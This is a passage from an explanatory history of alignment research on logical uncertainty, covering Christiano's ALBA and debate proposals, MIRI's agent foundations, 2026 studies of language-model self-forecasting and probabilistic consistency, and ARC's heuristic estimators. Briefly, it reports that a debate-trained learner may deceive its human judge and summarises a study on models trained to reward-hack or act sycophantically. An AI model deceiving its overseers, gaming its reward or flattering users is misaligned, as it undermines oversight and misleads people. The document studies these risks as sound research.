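Christiano and Yudkowsky had discussed a broader version of this disagreement, about safety problems in general, in March 2016. In a comment on Arbital, Christiano says that he wants to turn almost all of these problems into learning problems. For example, people would reject plans with huge side effects, and the system would learn to avoid them. He argues that it is then "an empirical question" which problems are hard. His post objects to hand-coded rules, and he extends that objection even to probabilistic reasoning, which he thinks agents should learn for themselves.

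Yudkowsky (2016) replied that he was nervous about whether anyone could test the difference "before the mission-critical stage". If simple learners behaved badly, Christiano might say that more predictive power would fix the problem, and the world might end before anyone found out. If they behaved well, Yudkowsky might say that the test cases were too much like the training cases. He did not object to trying both approaches in parallel.

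Christiano had a similar worry in "Learning and logic", where he declined to trust a model on hard sentences because people could check it only on easy ones. In his reply, Yudkowsky extends this worry to learned safety as a whole, arguing that good behavior in weak systems may not be evidence about how strong ones will behave.

### Prosaic alignment and agent foundations

Christiano's approach became known as prosaic alignment, meaning the effort to align AI built by methods like today's machine learning, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, compared it with MIRI's agent foundations in 2017. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone design or repair one. He thought training systems to reason in ways people approve of was more promising, a view he based heavily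 on Christiano's writing. Allowing for other research, he put the chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help to build aligned AI at about 10%. Dewey still favored funding some of it, partly because few others would, and he acknowledged that a theory of logical uncertainty might be necessary for reliability.

Soares replied that small early choices can cause lasting trouble. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this choice was still causing security flaws decades later. He also said that MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any realistic reasoner faces it, not because the institute had a particular disaster in mind.

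Christiano gave his own approach roughly even odds of being workable and thought MIRI considered it obviously unworkable. He thought people should try the easy approaches extensively before turning to a very hard one. MIRI's Rob Bensinger replied that the two sides also disagreed about which approaches looked easy.

### Learning, reasoning and ALBA

Christiano had in mind ALBA, his plan for training aligned learners in steps. It starts with a weak system that people can train to act in ways they approve of. A person working slowly with many copies of that system should make better decisions than one copy alone. A stronger, faster system then learns from those decisions, and the process repeats. The plan depends on capability amplification, which is the gain from combining copies; informed oversight, which gives the trainer enough insight to judge the system's work; and red teams, which look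 for situations where the system would behave badly.

Taylor, a co-author of *Logical Induction* who was not then employed at MIRI, raised several objections in *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* (2017). Taylor argues that ALBA can match only rivals that get their abilities from learning, whereas "Agents don't just learn, they reason." A system can learn to recognize objects because it gets feedback on its answers, but feedback does not fully explain human philosophy. Powerful AI might also come from copying the organization of the brain, from something like natural selection, or from a better human understanding of reasoning. Taylor adds that nobody can analyze capability amplification formally without a model of people as reasoners with limited computing power, and such a model is close to what MIRI was looking for.

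Christiano mostly accepted Taylor's description of his position. He replied that learning was the dominant component of powerful AI and posed much harder safety problems than the other techniques under discussion. It was also where he got stuck when he tried to analyze the alternatives. He did not expect a formal argument for ALBA, but hoped for an argument that rested on plausible empirical assumptions and very good evidence for them. He also agreed that any alignment scheme would need a better understanding of deliberation, though he wanted to find out exactly which parts mattered rather than seek a general account of good reasoning.

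The cryptographer Wei Dai then asked whether the two programmes were alternatives or complements. Christiano hoped for safe versions of every important ingredient of AI that people could safely combine, which makes them sound like complements. But he also described MIRI's implicit view, in what he called a caricature, as the belief that learning leads to doom and people need another route, which makes MIRI's work a substitute. He thought adding search and planning to ALBA would be straightforward, but he found it hard to say what a useful technique for logic would be, other than to "run your agent for a while". Dai took this to mean that MIRI's work might be more useful to Christiano as a substitute.

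Dai also doubted that anyone could become confident in a learned reasoner. People could try to understand what good reasoning is and show that the system does it, but a learned component is too opaque for that. They could instead try to show that the system reaches much the same conclusions as people deliberating in ideal conditions, but tests could miss the rare cases where it does not. Christiano replied that he would happily use a toaster made by a less capable engineer whom he had watched at work, even without a theory of toaster design. Dai answered that people have plenty of experience with toasters and textbooks, and that nobody around today could exploit a subtle mistake in a textbook, but a superintelligent rival might.

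### Debate, and whether agents need logic

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI safety via debate, in which two learners argue about a question and a human judge picks the winner. Each learner has an incentive to expose flaws in the other's case. Because the reward depends on one question, each also has an incentive to stick to relevant points, an incentive that Christiano's challenger lacked. But a learner rewarded by a human judge may gain by deceiving the judge, as Christiano had warned in 2016.

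Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher who co-wrote *Inductive Coherence*, argued in 2019 that sufficiently advanced agents need something like logic. An agent that has learned the rules of chess can improve by thinking through many games before it plays its first. It could also practice reasoning about programs it can run, then apply the same methods to programs it can't. This would rely on the transfer from easy cases to hard ones that Christiano had hoped to avoid.

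The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy disagreed. Kosoy preferred to start from what an agent should achieve, such as a limit on how much reward it loses compared with the best strategy, and saw a clear link between reward and prediction but not between reward and logic. Kosoy suggested a learner that would benefit from thinking ahead without proving any theorems. It can run any program on an attached computer for a limited time. In its spare time, it might discover that a long but fast program gives the same results as a short but slow one, and use the fast one when it has to act.

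Demski accepted that trying to model how people judge mathematical claims had led to infeasible methods such as logical induction. He thought logical induction at least gave some idea of what judging these claims well would mean, though people must do it in some other way that had yet to be explained. Kosoy said logical induction had encouraged a move toward models that describe only part of the world, but did not think logic was the important part of it.

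## Tests on language models and Christiano's later theory, 2022 to 2026

When Demski and Kosoy debated whether advanced agents need logic, no learned system could do research mathematics. Language models now regularly solve problems that leading mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, as Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues note in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026). In their study, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra settled nine open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its solutions come with versions written for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

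### Proofs that a program can check

These proofs support Christiano's bet on learning over hand-coded rules, but they belong to the easier part of his problem. Lean accepts or rejects a proof, and that result can serve as a reward. Christiano already expected reinforcement learning to work wherever a computer could check the answer. His harder case was a statement that nobody can settle. A system's success at proving theorems does not show what probability it would give such a statement, or how good that probability would be.

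The study's main question is closer to this one. Khaitan and colleagues had the model choose 100 unsolved problems in the field that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. The model estimated its probability of success on each, then worked on them for almost three weeks with access to the literature and computing tools. The researchers later excluded 13 problems because eight already had solutions, two had faulty statements that allowed trivial answers, and three were not clear true-or-false questions.

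On the remaining 87, the model's average stated chance of success was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions. It found nine, a success rate of 0.103. Its forecasts scored worse than forecasting 50% for every problem would have. But a problem it solved had a higher forecast than one it failed to solve about 71% of the time (an AUROC of 0.714), so the forecasts had some value for ranking. The model solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more, and five of the other 70. Khaitan and colleagues found that it repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction, which only turns the problem into a different one, for a full proof.

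Some of the nine Lean proofs assume geometric facts because Lean's library does not yet cover them. The model also chose the problems itself, which probably made its overconfidence look worse, since problems selected for a high estimated chance of success will include many whose chance was overestimated.

The model forecast its own success, not whether the conjectures are true. A model could correctly assign a conjecture a probability near 1 and still have little chance of proving it. The forecasts could also be checked within weeks, unlike the statements that worried Christiano. But he wanted a system to be able to judge logical questions with any logical skill it uses to earn rewards, and this model could solve hard problems without predicting well which ones it would solve.

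### Dutch books against 15 models

Researchers can measure consistency without knowing the right answers. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) does this for forecasts of stock returns in 100 cases, each a particular stock on a particular day. The researchers showed a model the stock's last 60 daily returns and asked about the next one, which could fall into any of four ranges. They asked for the probability of each range and of every combination of ranges, 14 questions in all. They asked each question in a separate session, so the model could not see its other answers. Christiano had planned to question his predictor in the same way.

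A computer then looked for the bets that would guarantee the largest profit at the model's stated probabilities. In one case, the model gave 40.00% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to one or the other. The first two add up to only 78.33%. Someone who bet on the fall, on the rise and against the combination, with a third of the total stake on each bet, would make about 1.1 cents per dollar whatever the stock did.

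The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, though the more consistent models tended to be more accurate.

Richer logical relations made answers less consistent. Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the questions were linked. In the linked sets, some answers had to add up exactly to another. For GPT-OSS-120B, the links raised the guaranteed profit by about 0.1 cents per dollar when they connected two stocks, and by 0.2 cents when they connected two days. Both increases are small, but the second equals the model's average on the basic questions. Logical sentences can have far more connections than stock forecasts, so this is a bad sign for Christiano's harder case.

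When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions at once, its inconsistency almost disappeared, so it could evidently make its answers agree when it had them together. Christiano's rule that separate copies of the predictor must answer separately therefore makes a large difference, because a test that shows all the questions together may not reveal the inconsistency. Inconsistency rose sharply when the person asking added the irrelevant remark that their gut feeling was "around 70%".

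Andrews and Sarkar also asked about returns on single days two, five and ten years ahead, which nobody can check yet, and found guaranteed profits of 0.7 to 0.8 cents. Their method therefore doesn't need known answers, and Christiano's game was meant not to need them either. However, it tests forecasts of real-world events with a few possible outcomes, rather than judgments about long computations.

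### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, used bets like these to train models. The main experiments used a small version of the Qwen2.5 language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and training repeated four steps:

1. A program generates statements whose logical relations it knows, such as a statement and its negation, or the same statement in a Russian yes/no question and an English true/false question.
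2. The model gives each statement a probability.
3. The program works out the best guaranteed bet. For a statement and its negation, the profit is half the gap between their total probability and 1. For two wordings of one statement, it is half the difference between the two probabilities.
4. Training adjusts the model to reduce both this profit and its errors on a set of real-world facts.

In the first experiment, the model became far more consistent, but two of the four runs collapsed. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse. A model could give every statement a probability of 50%, which is consistent but uninformative, or give extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth.

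Dragonevskiy then added a truth anchor, which penalizes the model for errors on statements in the bets whose truth the program knows. Over ten runs, the typical profit from betting on a statement and its negation was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 for models trained only on facts. A profit of 0.282 means the sum of the two probabilities is off from 1 by about 0.56, as it would be if a model gave 78% to both a statement and its negation. The original model's figure was 0.237, so training on facts alone had made it slightly less consistent. Accuracy on new facts was about the same with or without the bets. Eight of the ten runs met the test for stability.

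An ablation, which removes part of a method to measure what it contributes, tested the anchor without the bets. The anchor alone reduced the negation figure from 0.282 to 0.118, and the bets accounted for the rest of the fall. On different wordings of the same statement, the anchor alone did not help, but adding the bets reduced the average profit from 0.137 to 0.041. The training also improved consistency on chains of comparisons (if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C), which the bets had never covered.

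In a model with 7 billion parameters, the negation figure fell from 0.118 to zero, but the improvement across wordings narrowly missed the target Dragonevskiy had set in advance. In one of four runs, accuracy on facts fell to near chance, and another run just missed the stability target. Four later runs with different settings all stayed stable, which suggests that the method needs new settings for each size of model, though four runs are too few to be sure. Even before this training, the larger model had looked very consistent on most types of question, but it was also almost completely confident on nearly all of them, so low inconsistency at that size may partly reflect unwarranted confidence.

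This is close to Christiano's game. Dragonevskiy cites *Logical Induction* but not "Learning and logic", so the comparison below is an interpretation and not part of the study.

| Christiano's game | Nearest part of Dragonevskiy's training |
|---|---|
| Dividing φ into the cases where ψ holds and fails | Bets on a statement and its negation, which is the special case where φ is trivially true |
| Adding an instance to a general claim | None |
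| Equal probabilities for obviously equivalent sentences | Bets on two wordings of one statement |
| Probability 1 for observed facts | Penalties for errors on statements of known truth |
| The challenger, A | An exact calculation in most experiments, and a small trained network in one |

In the experiment with a trained challenger, a small network divided its money among eight bets, four of them genuine and four decoys that could not guarantee a profit. It learned to put about 75% of its money on the genuine bets without any information about which they were. The model that trained against it became about as consistent as one that trained against the exact calculation.

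The challenger in this experiment picked its questions from a short list, while Christiano's would have to compose its own from an unlimited supply of sentences. The relevance problem did not come up, because the experimenter had already decided which statements mattered. The collapses are more informative. Christiano's first check would catch a predictor that gave 50% to everything, since 50% cannot equal 50% plus 50%. It would not catch a consistent set of false beliefs. His only protection against those is the observed facts and the computations the challenger can work through.

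Dragonevskiy also proves that ordinary language-model training can produce inconsistency even when it works perfectly. Suppose two equally prolific authors disagree about a claim, and each wrote 80% of the text in their own usual style. A perfect predictor will give the claim a probability of 80% in one style and 20% in the other. More data will not close this gap, because the training never compares the two answers. This is a good reason to penalize inconsistency directly, as Christiano proposed.

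### Consistent and wrong

Consistency checks can expose bad probabilities, but *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) shows that a predictor can pass every check while its answers have nothing to do with the truth. A predictor can also be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things happen, but inconsistent. Suppose that an event happens half the time, and a predictor gives it 100% when it will happen and 0% when it won't, but always gives its negation 50%. Each answer is calibrated, yet the two probabilities never add up to 1. Kato's method uses inconsistency to calculate a minimum amount of miscalibration, but a predictor whose minimum is zero may still be badly wrong.

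*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) makes consistency more useful by combining it with predictability. Its algorithm starts with a few random true-or-false labels and adds or revises labels one at a time, searching for a set in which no two labels contradict each other and the model can predict each label from all the others. It then trains the model on these labels.

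On grade-school mathematics, this gave 77.0% accuracy, against 78.1% for training on the correct labels. On questions about common misconceptions, it gave 90.9%, against 92.0% for the correct labels, while an earlier method that relies on logical consistency alone reached only 63%. The algorithm also guessed an author's gender from blog posts with about 80% accuracy. People managed 60%, so the algorithm was not just copying human judgment.

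Wen and colleagues think that predictability contributed most to the algorithm's results. Consistency mainly prevented useless solutions, such as giving every example the same label. Predictability adds a test that Christiano's "dumb" arbiter lacked, because it can count against an answer that is implausible but not contradictory. However, it works only for concepts that the model already has. When the researchers secretly defined good poems as those that mention the sun, the algorithm did no better than chance. For a statement that nobody can check, people would have to trust that the model had found the concept they meant, which is close to the leap of faith that Christiano wanted to avoid.

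Training a model to agree with itself can also make bad behavior more stable. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven methods that reward a model for agreeing with itself. These methods compare a model's answers across prompts or samples but do not check whether the answers obey the laws of probability. This second round of training reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment (broader misbehavior caused by training on narrow bad advice) in 72%. But sycophancy, here agreeing with a user's wrong answer, fell in only 25% of runs and usually got worse.

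Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy is a stable habit, so training a model to be more consistent makes it sycophantic more reliably, whereas reward hacking takes many forms and is easier to disrupt. But training models on their own answers without selecting for agreement reduced reward hacking about as well and did not increase sycophancy. The increase in sycophancy from consistency training was also close to zero in models that had already been through standard training to follow instructions. The finding is narrower than the paper's title might suggest, but it is a practical reason to pair consistency training with an independent check on the answers.

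### Heuristic estimators

By the time of these experiments, Christiano had returned to theory at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from the way mathematicians make educated guesses. For example, a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Nobody knows how to prove how often x and x + 2 are both prime, but assuming the two events are independent gives a probability of about 1/(ln N)², or about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N.

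This guess can be revised. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. The same method would predict infinitely many primes x for which x + 1 is also prime, until someone noticed that one of the two numbers must be even.

Christiano and colleagues want a program that can make and revise such guesses, which they call a heuristic estimator. It takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best estimate. A proof checker has no opinion until it receives a proof, but a heuristic estimator always gives an answer. They list six properties that it should have:

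- It should estimate a known constant correctly.
- Its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates.
- It should respect proofs.
- It should ignore irrelevant arguments.
- The order and repetition of arguments should make no difference.
- It should treat quantities as independent until an argument connects them.

They knew of no estimator with all six. The rule about sums keeps the main idea of Christiano's first check from 2016, that the probability of a sentence should equal the total probability of the cases that make it up. The rule about order addresses part of an older worry, that someone could manipulate a reasoner by choosing which theorems to prove first. But Christiano and colleagues accept that a valid argument can sometimes make an estimate worse, so someone who chose which arguments to present could still mislead the estimator.

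The estimator also evaluates arguments without having to search for relevant ones, a task that Christiano's challenger had no incentive to do well.

### Matching random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later gave this research a more concrete target, which it calls the matching sampling principle. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains the principle through the problem of estimating how often an AI system will do something catastrophic. Running the system on random inputs and counting the catastrophes fails when they are very rare. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10^18 runs to see it once. Someone who understood this structure could estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply them.

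The principle holds that for any type of neural network, there is an estimator that can do at least as well as sampling in about the same time, if it receives a suitable explanation of the particular network. Write M(x) for the network's output on input x, and G for the estimate of its average output. In the time that sampling would take to run 1/ε² inputs, the estimator should achieve

(G − average of M)² ≤ ε² × variance of M,

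which is the squared error one would expect from sampling. The explanation may be about as large as the network itself, and no person needs to understand it. To stop the explanation from simply stating the answer, ARC's full version requires good estimates, on average, across many randomly chosen questions about the network.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not defined formally. Roughly, it must work from the network's structure and may not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, a sampler will estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator that otherwise expects an average of 0 will raise its estimate only for those hundred inputs until it has an explanation for the pattern. Christiano's 2016 objection to transfer rested on the same concern.

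*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that beats sampling, both in theory and in experiments, for simple wide networks whose parameters are still random. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure that the estimator must account for. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) admits that ARC does not fully understand a single nontrivial example of how to find and use such structure. ARC hopes to record the structure as training creates it. It would also need to define precisely the behavior it wants, and the researcher says ARC has recently spent very little time on this.

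ARC and MIRI both want a theory of how to make good guesses with limited computing power, but their aims differ. MIRI looked for a general account of good reasoning, and logical induction covers every sentence in a formal language but guarantees good probabilities only in the long run. ARC wants estimates of particular facts about a particular network, and its standard applies at any given amount of computing time. It also wants to use the theory to inspect and train machine-learned systems rather than to describe an ideal reasoner. MIRI parted with its agent foundations team in 2024 and has since concentrated on public communication and AI policy.

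Reasoning under logical uncertainty is still part of the work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's methods often treat quantities as "subjectively" uncorrelated, and an ARC researcher explains subjective probability as the best guess of a smart gambler with limited computing power. The researcher gives the example of assigning a 50% chance that the trillionth digit of pi is even.
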